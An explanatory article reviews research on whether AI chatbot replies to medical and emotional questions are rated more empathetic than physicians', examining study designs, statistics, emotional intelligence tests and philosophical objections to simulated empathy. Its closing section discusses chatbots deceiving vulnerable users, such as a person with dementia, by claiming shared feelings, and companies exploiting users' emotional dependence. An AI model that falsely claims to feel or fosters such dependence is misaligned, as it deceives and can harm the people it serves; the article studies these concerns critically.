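# Chatbot answers rated more empathetic than physicians', and the concerns about simulated empathy

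## What did the 2023 study find, and what earned the chatbot its ratings?

In December 2022, three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a team led from the University of California San Diego gave it 195 medical questions that people had posted on Reddit and physicians had answered there. ChatGPT is a chatbot built on a language model, an AI system that is trained on text and writes replies. Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, had clinicians compare the two sets of answers without telling them which was which. The clinicians preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of their judgments and rated its answers as much more empathetic. *JAMA Internal Medicine* published the results in April 2023, and the empathy result made the news. Harvard Health's *Can AI answer medical questions better than your doctor?*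 quotes a headline about ChatGPT outperforming physicians in compassion. A later pooled analysis of 13 studies, *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, found a similar result for empathy.

Ayers and colleagues measured perceived empathy, which is how empathetic a reader judges a reply to be, so their study doesn't show that the chatbot was compassionate. Writers on medicine usually separate cognitive empathy, which is working out what another person feels and why, from affective empathy, which is feeling something in response. The review *Large Language Models and Empathy* uses this division. *Your pain is not mine*, a critique of the place empathy now holds in medical care, adds that the two involve different neural networks, although they can operate at the same time. The study measured neither kind. Its clinicians rated only the text of the replies, so a system that feels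 nothing can score higher than a worried doctor who types nine words. The clinicians were also third-party raters, meaning that they judged replies written for someone else, and none of the patients who had asked the questions took part.

### How the comparison worked

During the pandemic, electronic messages from patients rose 1.6-fold, and each one added 2.3 minutes of work in the health record. Ayers and colleagues wanted to know whether a chatbot could help doctors answer them. US privacy rules kept the researchers from entering real patient messages into ChatGPT, so they used r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum with about 474,000 members where volunteers answer medical questions and moderators check the volunteers' credentials.

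The researchers drew 195 exchanges at random from October 2022, each with a question and a reply from a verified physician. On 22 and 23 December they pasted the full text of each question into a fresh ChatGPT session, then running on GPT-3.5, and saved the reply. They cut phrases that revealed the source, such as "I'm an artificial intelligence", and put the two replies in random order. Three clinicians from a team of five then read each exchange, making 585 evaluations in total. Each clinician picked the better reply and rated both for the quality of the information and for "the empathy or bedside manner provided". The empathy scale had five options, from "not empathetic" to "very empathetic", which the researchers scored from 1 to 5.

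ChatGPT's replies averaged 3.65 for empathy, compared with 2.15 for the physicians', and 4.13 for quality, compared with 3.26. Across the three raters, 45.1% of ChatGPT's replies had an average empathy score of 4 or more, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'. ChatGPT's replies were also much longer, averaging 211 words to the physicians' 52.

The gap sounds larger or smaller depending on the statistic. The university's press release, the Qualcomm Institute's *Study finds ChatGPT outperforms physicians in providing high-quality, empathetic advice*, gave the empathy result as "9.8 times higher", which is 45.1% divided by 4.6%. In replies, that is 88 against nine. A ratio that rests on nine replies is fragile. The paper's confidence interval for the physicians' share runs from 2.1% to 7.7%, and if ChatGPT's share stays at 45.1%, the ratio could be anything from about 6 to about 21. The choice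 of threshold matters as well. Lower it by one step, to "moderately empathetic", and the shares become 85.1% and 19.5%, a ratio of 4.4. (The paper calls scores below 3 "less than slightly empathetic", but on its own scale 3 means "moderately".)

The paper also describes the physicians' replies as 41% less empathetic, because 2.15 is 41% below 3.65. Such percentages make sense for weights or distances, which have a true zero, but this scale starts at 1 only because the researchers numbered it that way. If the same five options were numbered from 0 to 4, the same ratings would make the physicians' replies 57% less empathetic. The difference of 1.5 points is the same with either numbering, so it is the fairest short summary, and it is still large for a five-point scale. The average physician reply was rated just above "slightly empathetic", and the average ChatGPT reply between "moderately empathetic"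 and "empathetic".

### A head injury and a cough

The paper includes six of the exchanges with their scores. In one, a runner had hit their head on a metal bar and had a lump, a headache and a sore neck. The physician listed eight warning signs and told the runner to rush to the emergency room if any of them developed within 24 hours. ChatGPT recommended seeing a professional, explained what a concussion is, listed eight signs of its own and suggested rest. The physician's reply scored higher on quality, 4.67 against 4.33, but ChatGPT's scored higher on empathy, 4.67 against 2.33, and all three raters preferred it.

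The physician's lead on quality is slight. It is a third of a point, which is the difference one of the three raters would make by changing a score by one point. ChatGPT's lead on empathy is seven times as large, which is odd because its reply expresses no sympathy. It names no feeling and offers no "sorry to hear that", though it does explain itself and acknowledge that "you may be fine". Raters who had to score empathy *or bedside manner* could reasonably give credit for that, but most people mean something rather different by empathy.

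For the question about a cough, however, two of the three raters preferred the physician's answer. Someone had been coughing for three or four weeks, slept badly and asked whether it could harm the lungs. The physician suggested pseudoephedrine, warned of rebound congestion, said that it "just takes time", and added that a cough that is worse at night might be mild asthma, for which an inhaler could be worth trying. ChatGPT advised a visit to a health care provider, plenty of fluids, a humidifier, over-the-counter medicine and hand washing. ChatGPT still averaged slightly higher on both scales, 4.00 against 3.67 for quality and 3.00 against 2.67 for empathy, so the raters' preference must have depended on something the scales didn't measure. Perhaps they preferred the physician's answer because the guess about asthma was specific to this cough, while ChatGPT's advice would suit almost any.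 Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing, made a related criticism in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study comparing physician and AI chatbot responses*, collected on publication day, where she called the question "Which response is better?" rather vague.

### Weak points in the design

Ayers and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had piloted or validated the empathy item. A single score also doesn't show whether a reader thought the patient was understood or was responding to politeness or thoroughness. Quality and empathy scores had a correlation of 0.59 for the physicians' replies and 0.32 for ChatGPT's. An abrupt reply may have lost points on both scales for being abrupt.

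The raters were coauthors of the paper, which matters more if they could tell which answers came from the chatbot. James Davenport, a professor of information technology at the University of Bath, told the Science Media Centre that length and style "surely made it obvious in practice". Harvard Health also doubts that the blinding held for every answer. A clinician who recognizes a chatbot might mark it up or down, so the direction of any bias is unclear, but the result needed repeating with outside raters.

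The raters did not score accuracy separately. The authors say that raters considered it when they judged quality, but it is unclear how carefully they checked. In another printed exchange, about a swallowed toothpick, ChatGPT wrote that without symptoms it was "safe to assume" that the toothpick had passed through the digestive system. The physician said only that it had probably reached the intestines. Davenport thought the physician's answer was more accurate, but all three raters preferred ChatGPT's.

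The physicians compared with ChatGPT were unpaid volunteers answering strangers in public, with no existing relationship with the patients and no medical record to consult. Vannacci, Bonaiuti and Ravaldi (2023), in *Machine-Made Empathy?*, a letter to the same journal, pointed out that the physicians wrote in the style of a social network while ChatGPT wrote in its standard chat style. They suggested that telling the chatbot to answer like a Reddit user might have made the comparison fairer. According to the Qualcomm Institute release, members of the study team found that the exchanges reflected their clinical experience. That may be true of the questions, but it is harder to believe of the physicians' answers, a quarter of which ran to 17 words or fewer. Researchers who use the forum now tend to be more careful. Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Pilot Evaluation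 of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, took 50 new questions from r/AskDocs to test a scoring scheme on newer models. They treated the physicians' replies as examples of what is publicly available and explicitly declined to use them as a benchmark of how physicians perform.

The most obvious alternative explanation for ChatGPT's higher ratings is that its replies were longer. Ayers and colleagues tested this by repeating the comparison with only the physicians' longer replies. Raters still preferred ChatGPT 71.4% of the time against replies above the median length and 62.0% of the time against the longest quarter. The physicians' empathy and quality scores were higher in that longest quarter, but still significantly below ChatGPT's. However, even the longest quarter included replies of about 62 words, less than a third of ChatGPT's average length, while three quarters of ChatGPT's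 replies exceeded 168 words.

The check does show that ChatGPT's advantage shrank as the physicians wrote more. Davenport concluded that ChatGPT might have no advantage at equal length. The trend cannot prove this, because physicians who wrote more may also have taken more care in other ways. A proper test holds length equal from the start, and later teams ran one by capping the chatbot's word count.

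People may read a longer message as a sign of effort or concern, as Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) note in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*. A 200-word reply is decent evidence of effort if a volunteer wrote it but shows little if a chatbot did, and a rater who cannot see the source may give the same credit to both. Length alone does not guarantee a high rating, however. When someone asked about bleeding and a painful swelling, ChatGPT sent a long reply that listed possible causes, including anal cancer, and the raters gave it 2.00 for empathy.

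The paper's conclusions were more modest than the headlines. It acknowledged that it had tested questions in isolation, whereas real physicians often know the patient. Much of a real inbox consists of requests for appointments, refills and test results. Patients might judge empathy differently from clinicians, and might object to hearing from a machine. The paper proposed that a chatbot draft replies for clinicians or their staff to edit, and that randomized trials then measure the effect on patients and burnout. Adam Poliak, the second author, said in the Qualcomm Institute release that the solution "isn't throwing your doctor out altogether".

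### The same replies, with true and false labels

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, later recruited laypeople in the United States through two crowdsourcing sites to rate replies from a random 65 of the 195 exchanges. Each participant read one question and one reply, imagined being the patient, and rated the reply from 1 to 5 on empathy and four other qualities. The experiment also varied the source label, which is what participants were told about who wrote the reply. The label was false in two of the four conditions. After exclusions, 1,454 people remained, and their average empathy ratings were as follows.

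| Who wrote the reply | Readers told "chatbot" | Readers told "physician" |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.30 (246 people) | 3.65 (475 people) |
| Physician | 2.33 (230 people) | 2.58 (503 people) |

ChatGPT's text scored about one point higher than the physicians' under either label. Changing the label from "chatbot" to "physician" added 0.35 points for ChatGPT's text and 0.25 for the physicians'. The label therefore affected the ratings, as it has in other experiments of this kind, but the text had an effect more than three times as large. With accurate labels on both, ChatGPT still led by 3.30 to 2.58. This largely addresses the concern about using coauthors as raters, but not the concern about the physicians' replies, because they are the same replies. Ruben and colleagues acknowledge that anonymous posts to strangers probably don't fairly represent how physicians write to their own patients.

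The paper reports an overall replication of the 2023 result, with averages of 3.25 for ChatGPT's replies and 2.60 for the physicians', but no weighting of its four groups can produce these figures. The two ChatGPT groups averaged 3.30 and 3.65, so their combined average cannot be 3.25, and 2.60 is higher than the average of either physician group. ChatGPT is ahead by 0.65 points on the overall averages and by about one point on the group averages, so the size of the gap is uncertain within that range.

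The groups also differ greatly in size. The analysis included only 476 people told "chatbot", against 978 told "physician". Ruben and colleagues recruited 2,484 participants and dropped anyone who failed an attention check, could not summarize the question, or misremembered who had supposedly written the reply. If the random assignment was even, about 79% of the "physician" readers passed these checks, but only 38% of the "chatbot" readers did. Perhaps many people told "chatbot" did not register the label. Those who did may be unusually alert to it or have stronger views about machines, which could make the measured effect of the label inaccurate. The comparison between texts is safer, because under each label the two groups are close in size.

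### What was in the text

Ruben and colleagues also tried to find out what the raters were responding to. Eleven student assistants, who did not know that a chatbot was involved, scored every reply for 13 features on a three-point scale. ChatGPT's replies contained more validation of the patient's feelings (1.81 against 1.19 for the physicians), more active listening (2.41 against 1.56) and more collaborative language (2.37 against 1.42). The widest gap was in how hurried the replies seemed (1.11 against 2.42). Validation, the most openly emotional of these features, showed the smallest gap of the four. That fits the head injury case, where a reply that expressed no sympathy scored 4.67.

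The researchers then grouped the features and tested how well the groups predicted empathy ratings. The groups explained 62% of the variation among physicians' replies but only 22% among ChatGPT's, probably because ChatGPT's replies resemble one another. If nearly all of them show signs of listening and taking time, those features cannot explain why some score higher than others. Both analyses compared replies only within one kind of author, so neither shows how much of the gap between physicians and ChatGPT the features account for. Word count was not among the 13 features, and a 52-word reply has little room for most of them.

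In their first study, Gueorguieva and colleagues compared replies from three language models and from hired writers with a background in psychology to non-medical posts by people seeking emotional support. Raters again found the models more empathetic, with average ratings of 4.14 to 4.20 for the models and 3.71 for the writers. Length cannot explain the difference this time, since the human replies were as long as those of one model and longer than those of the other two. The researchers marked each phrase in the replies as one of ten tactics, such as paraphrasing, validation, advice or self-disclosure, and looked for recurring sequences. One opening pattern fitted 88% to 92% of the models' replies and 61% of the human replies. It starts with an optional expression of feeling, restates and validates what the person said, may add some encouragement, and then moves on to advice and information.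 The human replies varied more, and 17% of them mentioned the writer's own experience, which the models' replies never did.

ChatGPT's replies from 2022 often follow this pattern. When a 28-year-old with high blood pressure wrote to r/AskDocs in a panic about a possible narrowing of the aorta, ChatGPT expressed sympathy, restated the worry and called the anxiety understandable, then explained the condition and recommended seeing a cardiologist. The physician also opened with sympathy, but then departed from the pattern by telling the patient that life expectancy describes groups and "YOU are not a statistic."

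Models use the template and also score well, but this does not prove that the template causes the high scores. To show that, someone would have to add or remove one tactic at a time and leave the rest of the reply unchanged. Ruben and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's phrases scored well partly because people do not expect them from a doctor. If so, the advantage should shrink as such phrases become routine in messages from clinics.

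## Do later comparisons and emotional intelligence tests agree?

Other teams soon repeated the comparison with different doctors, patients and models. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, a review that Howcroft and colleagues published in October 2025, covers 15 such studies from 2023 and 2024. In 13 of them, at least one chatbot scored significantly higher for empathy than the health professionals did. The two exceptions were both in dermatology. A slightly different set of 13 studies reported enough data to pool, and their pooled standardized mean difference was 0.87 in ChatGPT's favor (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). This measure divides the gap between two group averages by the spread of the scores, which makes studies with different rating scales comparable.

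### What an average of 0.87 means

Howcroft and colleagues translate 0.87 into a 73% chance that a ChatGPT reply will seem more empathetic than a professional's. The calculation assumes that the ratings of both kinds of reply follow bell curves with the same standard deviation. Draw one reply of each kind at random and subtract the professional's rating from ChatGPT's. On average the result is 0.87 standard deviations. Because both ratings vary, their difference varies more than either does alone, and its standard deviation is √2 times as large. The chance that ChatGPT's reply comes out ahead is then

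Φ(0.87 / √2) = Φ(0.62) ≈ 0.73,

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The two ends of the confidence interval give 65% and 80%. Even at 73%, the professional's reply wins more than one draw in four.

The results vary far more across studies than chance would explain, and Howcroft and colleagues attribute 97% of the variation to real differences between studies. The confidence interval describes only the average effect, so it is a poor guide to what the next study will find. The nine GPT-4 studies averaged 1.03, and the review reports a variance of 0.19 between their true effects. With that variance, the usual formula gives a range for the true effect in a tenth study from just below zero to about 2.1. The four GPT-3.5 studies averaged 0.51, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

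### Hurried volunteers and careful specialists

The 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues, whose physicians were Reddit volunteers, has one of the largest effects in the pool, 1.91, or a 91% chance by the same formula. Maida, Moccia and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT vs. neurologists*, found hardly any gap, with an effect of 0.15, or a 54% chance. Five neurologists wrote the human answers together in online meetings. 1,133 Italians with multiple sclerosis then compared these with ChatGPT's answers to the same four common questions, without knowing which was which.

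This study was also the only one of the 15 to use a validated empathy questionnaire, the ten-item Consultation and Relational Empathy scale, which is scored from 10 to 50. ChatGPT's lead came entirely from one question, about feeling more tired in summer, where it scored 34.2 and the neurologists 28.9. Averaged across the other three questions, the scores were level. On the question of whether tiring more easily on long walks meant a relapse, patients rated ChatGPT's answer slightly higher for empathy, but 61% preferred the neurologists' answer.

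The smaller gap could be due to the better questionnaire or to the extra care the neurologists took compared with the Reddit volunteers, and one study cannot separate the two explanations. *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for the second. Three doctors and three patients compared ChatGPT's answers to 263 questions with those in a printed handbook on inflammatory bowel disease, written mostly by specialists. They preferred ChatGPT's answers 48.4% of the time. The paper is inconsistent about which side had the higher average for empathy, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The three patients, however, rated the handbook's answers as more empathetic. ChatGPT also did worse on 20 questions that doctors and patients had answered together.

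So the chatbot's lead may depend on how much time the professionals had to write. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 clearly beat an expert panel in *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* (Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues, 2024). Physicians in that study rated GPT-4's answers 4.49 out of 5 for empathy and the panel's 3.07. Patients rated them 4.18 and 2.70, according to *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026). The two gaps are almost the same size, so the chatbot's advantage probably didn't come from using clinicians as raters.

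Empathy ratings also vary between chatbots. *Physician Versus Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Web-Based Questions* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared answers to autistic patients' questions in Chinese. ChatGPT averaged 3.64 for empathy, the physicians 3.13, and ERNIE Bot, a Chinese chatbot, 3.11.

### Clinicians who know the patient

Clinicians replied to their own patients with the medical record at hand in only two of the 15 studies. Small and colleagues compared GPT-4's drafts with staff replies to messages sent to internal medicine practices and found an effect of 0.48 in the model's favor. Reynolds and colleagues compared ChatGPT-3.5 with dermatologists and found an effect of −0.99, which means the chatbot had only a 24% chance of being rated higher. Physician raters clearly favored the dermatologists. Other raters also favored them, but the difference was not statistically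 significant.

The two studies show that a model can score either higher or lower on empathy than clinicians who know the patient. They cannot show why their results differ, because the studies also differed in specialty, model and measure of empathy. Averaging the results would give a slightly negative number that describes neither study. Comparisons with clinicians who know the patient matter most to a clinic considering a chatbot for its inbox, but they have the least evidence behind them.

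None of the 15 studies collected ratings from the people who had asked the questions. Wan and colleagues came closest with a randomized trial at an outpatient reception desk, where patients spoke and a nurse-supervised system built on GPT-3.5 answered aloud, but other people rated its empathy from transcripts. The raters in the Maida study had the disease being discussed, but they were reading answers to stock questions.

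### Shorter replies and longer conversations

Soroudi and colleagues tested the effect of length by having ChatGPT write full and brief answers to questions about breast reconstruction. According to Howcroft and colleagues, medical students rated the chatbot's answers overall as more empathetic than those of surgeons and other providers. The brief answers alone still scored higher, but the difference was no longer significant (P = 0.125). This is consistent with length accounting for part of the chatbot's higher ratings. But the study had so few ratings that it could easily have missed a real advantage for the chatbot's brief answers. In the pooled analysis, the interval for the study's GPT-4 result runs from −0.09 to 1.75.

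Richter and colleagues published a second review in July 2026, covering ten studies. They pooled four of them and reported an effect of 1.02. This adds little to the earlier estimate, because three of the four studies were already included in it. The figure is also hard to reproduce. Howcroft and colleagues give effects of 1.44, 0.80 and 0.15 for those three, and the fourth, by Yan and colleagues, found a difference close to zero. The plain average of the four is about 0.6, and the method Richter and colleagues used gives a result close to that when studies disagree this much. They also misread the Yan study, presenting its overall quality scores as empathy scores and its 20 jointly written answers as excerpts from consultations with several turns.

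*How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (Amelung, Bean and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 back-and-forth conversations from a collection of 1,800 in which people acted out a medical scenario and asked a language model what to do. Two experts scored the transcripts with an instrument designed for selecting medical students. The models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, were nearly always polite. On sensitivity, which covers empathy and validation, GPT-4o received one positive score, two neutral and one negative. The models were weakest at structuring, which means asking the right questions in a sensible order and checking that the patient has understood.

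Some of these faults can appear only over several replies, so a study that rates only first replies would miss them. The models tended to say they were sorry to hear about the first complaint, but later raised alarming possibilities without expressing sympathy. One told a user with stomach pain and vomiting that the symptoms were likely to pass. A turn later it called the vomiting "a cause for concern", without acknowledging the change. When the user asked twice how urgent it was, the model replied that it could find no information.

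Twelve conversations are very few, however, and Amelung and colleagues chose the longest ones for their two scenarios. Those conversations may have run long because they were going badly. They were also chosen so that half ended with the user having the wrong plan. No physicians held the same conversations, so the study can show weaknesses in the models but not whether a doctor typing in the same chat window would do better.

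### Tests with right answers

All of these studies depend on readers' impressions, whereas tests of ability emotional intelligence use tasks with scored answers to measure skill at recognizing, understanding and managing emotions. In 2023 Elyoseph and colleagues gave ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, the Levels of Emotional Awareness Scale, in which people read short scenes and write how the characters would feel. Answers that name specific or mixed feelings score higher than vague ones. ChatGPT beat the human average, but the scale rewards a rich emotional vocabulary, which a language model is almost certain to have.

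Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, used five multiple-choice tests instead. In December 2024 and January 2025, they gave each test ten times to each of six models: DeepSeek V3, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Copilot 365 and two versions of ChatGPT (GPT-4 and o1). The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the original validation studies. For another part of the project, Schlegel and colleagues also gave the tests to new samples of British and American adults, whose scores provide a second baseline.

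| Test | What it asks | Six models | Original human samples | New adult samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Test of Emotion Management | What someone in a bad situation should do | 78% | 52% | 69% (short form) |
| Situational Test of Emotion Understanding | What someone most likely feels, or why | 78% | 60% | 63% (short form) |
| Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test | Which two emotions a story describes | 85% | 67% | 68% |
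| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, regulation | What you would think when upset at work | 86% | 56% | 54% |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, management | What you would do when a colleague or client is upset | 75% | 45% | 54% |

In one item from the regulation test, you have finished an important project, and you are irritated because your boss complains that you neglected your other work. You pick the two thoughts that best match your own from a list of four: you should have been better organized, bosses are never fully satisfied, the client was very pleased, and your boss is always unfair and you might quit. The second and third count as healthy, because in one you accept the situation and in the other you turn to something positive. In the first you blame yourself, and in the last you blame someone else. You earn a point for picking both healthy thoughts, half a point for one, and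 nothing for neither.

Picking two thoughts at random would earn half a point on average, so guessing scores 50% on this test. The two human samples scored 56% and 54%. Many of these adults probably answered honestly about what they would think, since irritated people do blame themselves or their bosses. That is more likely than adults knowing so little about which thoughts help. A model doesn't have a boss or get irritated. Its score of 86% shows that it can identify the thoughts the test's designers consider healthy, but the test compares that ability with people's habits.

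### How much the scores prove

The original human samples probably exaggerate the models' lead. Four of the five came from universities, and most of those participants were students. The lead falls from 25 points to about 19 when the models are compared with the newer adult samples, which averaged 62%. On the first test it falls from 26 points to nine, although the short form may contain easier items. None of the samples consisted of clinicians, so the results cannot show how the models would compare with the doctors in the empathy studies.

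Memorization is a more serious concern because the full item lists for the first three tests are online and may have been in the models' training data. The regulation test's items are copyrighted, yet after adjusting for guessing, the models did about as well on it as on the first two tests, so memorization probably does not explain the whole result. Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests. The 467 people who took both versions averaged 62% on the originals and 63% on the new ones, and other participants found most of the new scenarios clearly different from the old. This suggests that ChatGPT-4 did more than recall existing items, although it wrote the new ones just after working through the originals and receiving the correct answers to those it had missed. The new tests also varied in quality. People scored 68% on the original emotion knowledge test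 but only 47% on ChatGPT-4's version, which included several items where few people chose the supposedly correct answer.

The paper's statistical tests treat the 60 runs as 60 test-takers, but ten runs of one model are more like one person sitting the same test ten times. Scores barely varied between runs, which helps produce an effect size of 4.08 on the first test. That figure can't sensibly be read as a difference between populations. The problem doesn't affect the simpler finding that every model beat both human averages on every test.

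All five tests are also text-only. Schlegel and colleagues left out the part of the Geneva Emotional Competence Test that covers recognizing emotions from nonverbal cues. In *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI*, Parks, Atluru and colleagues (2025) argue that a text-only test measures what they call "linguistic affective competence", which is narrower than emotional intelligence. They add that many of the relevant skills, such as repairing a misstep, appear only over several turns. The chatbot company Inflection AI funded their paper. Schlegel and colleagues describe their own results as evidence of cognitive empathy and say that the results do not address affective empathy.

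### High test scores, low dialogue ratings

In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark called FACET to test whether the models that reason best about emotions also write the replies that seem most empathetic, as they would if the two were one ability. Nine models answered fixed-answer questions on recognizing emotions, predicting them, choosing a tactful response and grading the severity of a crisis. The models also wrote replies to people in distress, and a judge compared the replies in pairs. The wins and losses determined each model's Elo rating, a type of score also used to rank chess players.

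GPT-5 came second to Gemini 2.5 Pro on the fixed-answer questions in both languages, scoring 63.0% in Chinese and 53.8% in English, but in dialogue it came last in Chinese and eighth in English. Kimi K2 ranked sixth of the nine models on the English questions, with 46.9%, but first in English dialogue. Across all nine models, the rank correlation between the fixed-answer and dialogue results is about −0.3 in each language. With so few models, that is compatible with no relationship, but it does not support the idea that a single ability underlies both.

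In one example, a woman had prepared an anniversary dinner. Her husband came home late without a gift, although he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. GPT-5 briefly validated her feelings, then moved on to communication frameworks and a list of options. Doubao, the top model in Chinese, pointed out the contrast between the birthday he remembered and the anniversary he forgot. In English, GPT-5 ranked second for helping people regulate their emotions but last for matching the user's mood and for sounding natural.

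Gemini 2.5 Pro judged these comparisons and was also one of the nine models compared. It did not rank itself first in either language, but Lv and colleagues chose it partly because it marked down replies that were correct but formulaic. They also required very long replies to win by a clearer margin. Human raters in earlier studies gave high marks to long replies and to replies that followed a template, so they might have scored GPT-5 higher. The benchmark therefore shows only that test scores fail to predict Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgments of good support, and people might rank the models differently. All nine models date from 2025, so the ranking is already old.

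Kimi K2, which ranked first in English dialogue, chose the correct level of suicide risk in 51.7% of the English crisis cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked seventh in dialogue, did so in 72.2%. Someone who picked a chatbot for its warmth could still end up with one that is worse at judging how much danger a person is in.

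## Does it matter that the chatbot feels nothing?

A chatbot can earn high empathy ratings and do well on emotional intelligence tests without feeling anything. Its empathy is simulated, meaning that it produces language expressing understanding and concern, but nobody has shown that it feels either. Some philosophers and psychologists argue that such language is worth less without the feeling, and some call it deceptive. Their arguments include predictions about how people will react, which experiments have begun to test.

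### A doctor who worries with you

Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, conclude that empathic AI in medicine is "either impossible or unethical". They define clinical empathy as using one's own emotions to imagine what a particular moment, such as hearing a cancer diagnosis, feels like to the patient. They credit it with three benefits. Patients give a fuller history to a doctor who seems attuned to them. Patients are more likely to follow medical advice, about half of which goes unheeded, if they trust the doctor. That trust depends partly on whether the doctor seems worried when the patient describes something worrying. People with cancer cope better if they sensed the doctor's empathy when they discussed the diagnosis.

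The argument that AI empathy is impossible starts with the clinician's emotional response, which directs attention to what matters to this patient. On this view, an AI system has no such response and no intention to help, so it can only apply general patterns to the case, and any care it gives is accidental. "Accidental" has to mean that no concern for the patient produced the reply, rather than that the reply was lucky, since the models that took the emotional intelligence tests did far better than guessing. Montemayor and colleagues accept that AI may become good at cognitive empathy, but they compare a system with only that kind of empathy to a psychopath, who reads emotions well and feels no remorse.

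They deny that their argument depends on consciousness. They write that the person giving empathy needs no special inner feeling, and that the clinical benefits require the patient to *feel* empathized with. This concedes a good deal, because if the benefits depend on what patients perceive, an argument about what AI lacks cannot show that a chatbot will fail to produce them. A trial could measure whether patients tell a chatbot more or less than they tell a doctor, and whether they then take their medicine, which ratings of written replies do not measure.

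The argument that simulated empathy is "unethical" has two parts. The first is that it can deceive people, such as a person with dementia who believes that a machine cares. The second is that even patients who know they are talking to a machine may come to expect less from people if health systems call its output empathy while under pressure to pay for fewer hours of human care. Montemayor and colleagues would allow an openly labeled "smart journal" that helps people reflect on their feelings, provided nobody calls it empathy. Their worry about falling expectations is also a prediction, but testing it would take years.

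*Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* (2026), the protocol for a planned review, objects that health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. A chatbot could plausibly meet that definition, and requiring it to feel sets a stricter standard than the field normally uses. That is a fair point about the word "empathy", but it doesn't answer the charge of deception. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* (2024) makes that charge more precise by calling a reply untruthful if it seems to share an emotional experience. On this view, "I feel your pain" is false when a chatbot writes it, but "that sounds frightening" may be true.

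### Effort and recognition

Perry (2023), in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, bases the objection on the effort empathy takes. Joshua Wenger, a psychologist who has tested the idea, explains in Penn State's *Q&A* (2026) that empathizing uses up a person's emotional resources, so someone who does it for you signals that you matter to them. A chatbot's reply takes no such effort, so it cannot send that signal. Experiments can test whether recipients care about effort, as the argument assumes, and whether they see more of it in a person's reply than in a machine's, as it predicts.

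In *The Fundamental Fallacy of "Empathic AI"*, Kreitmair considers recognition more fundamental than empathy. Recognition, a term from Hegel, means roughly that two people acknowledge each other as people. Kreitmair argues that honesty and respect for a patient's autonomy presuppose recognition, that patients are justified in expecting it, and that a chatbot cannot give it, only imitate how people express it. A survey could show whether patients expect recognition and notice its absence, but not whether they are entitled to it.

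Recognition also brings responsibility. In *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) draw on Kreitmair to argue that a responsible professional must remain identifiable whenever advice requires clinical judgment. This objection seems to be the most durable because it would apply even if chatbots had feelings, since they still couldn't lose a license for giving bad advice.

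### The recipient's side

In *In praise of empathic AI*, Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues (2024) ask how AI's expressions of empathy make people feel, leaving aside whether AI can be empathic. They argue that human welfare could improve if more people feel heard and cared for. People tire of empathizing, avoid doing it for strangers and favor their own groups. ChatGPT showed none of these tendencies when the researchers tried it with prompts based on classic psychology experiments. These informal trials are weak evidence that chatbots are impartial, but a chatbot certainly doesn't get tired.

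They concede much of the critics' case. They call it dishonest and manipulative to deploy such a system without telling people what it is. They grant Perry's point that people may feel most cared for when someone has chosen to make an effort for them in particular. People who get used to inexhaustible sympathy may judge their friends harshly for offering less, and people who let a chatbot do their consoling may get worse at it, as drivers who rely on GPS may get worse at finding their way. A system that sympathizes with everything can also encourage someone who is planning to treat others badly. Users could become emotionally dependent, and companies could exploit their attachment.

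The disagreement is therefore narrower than the titles suggest. Both sides reject secret use but leave room for some openly labeled uses. The remaining disagreement is partly about a factual question, whether simulated empathy still works on people who know it is simulated.

### When readers know the source

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 people. Participants read short accounts of good and bad experiences, each followed by one reply from GPT-4 and one from a person, and rated both replies for compassion on a five-point scale. In the third experiment, the human replies came from volunteers at a Toronto crisis line. GPT-4's replies scored 0.83 points higher when participants didn't know the source and 0.38 points higher when the replies were accurately labeled.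 Participants preferred GPT-4's reply 74% of the time without labels and 62% with them.

So the labels removed more than half of the lead but did not reverse it. The comparison with experts is limited, however, because it included only five crisis responders, who had trained for telephone calls and were now writing to invented people. In a supplementary comparison, raters found the responders' replies no more compassionate than those of laypeople picked for their compassion. As in the 2023 study, the participants were third-party raters.

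In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) instead asked recipients how heard they felt. Participants described a difficult situation of their own, received a reply from Bing Chat or a person, and were told, truthfully or not, which had written it. The chatbot's replies made them feel more heard, but the AI label made them feel less heard. According to Ovsyannikova and colleagues, the two effects roughly canceled out, so people felt equally heard by either source when the labels were accurate.

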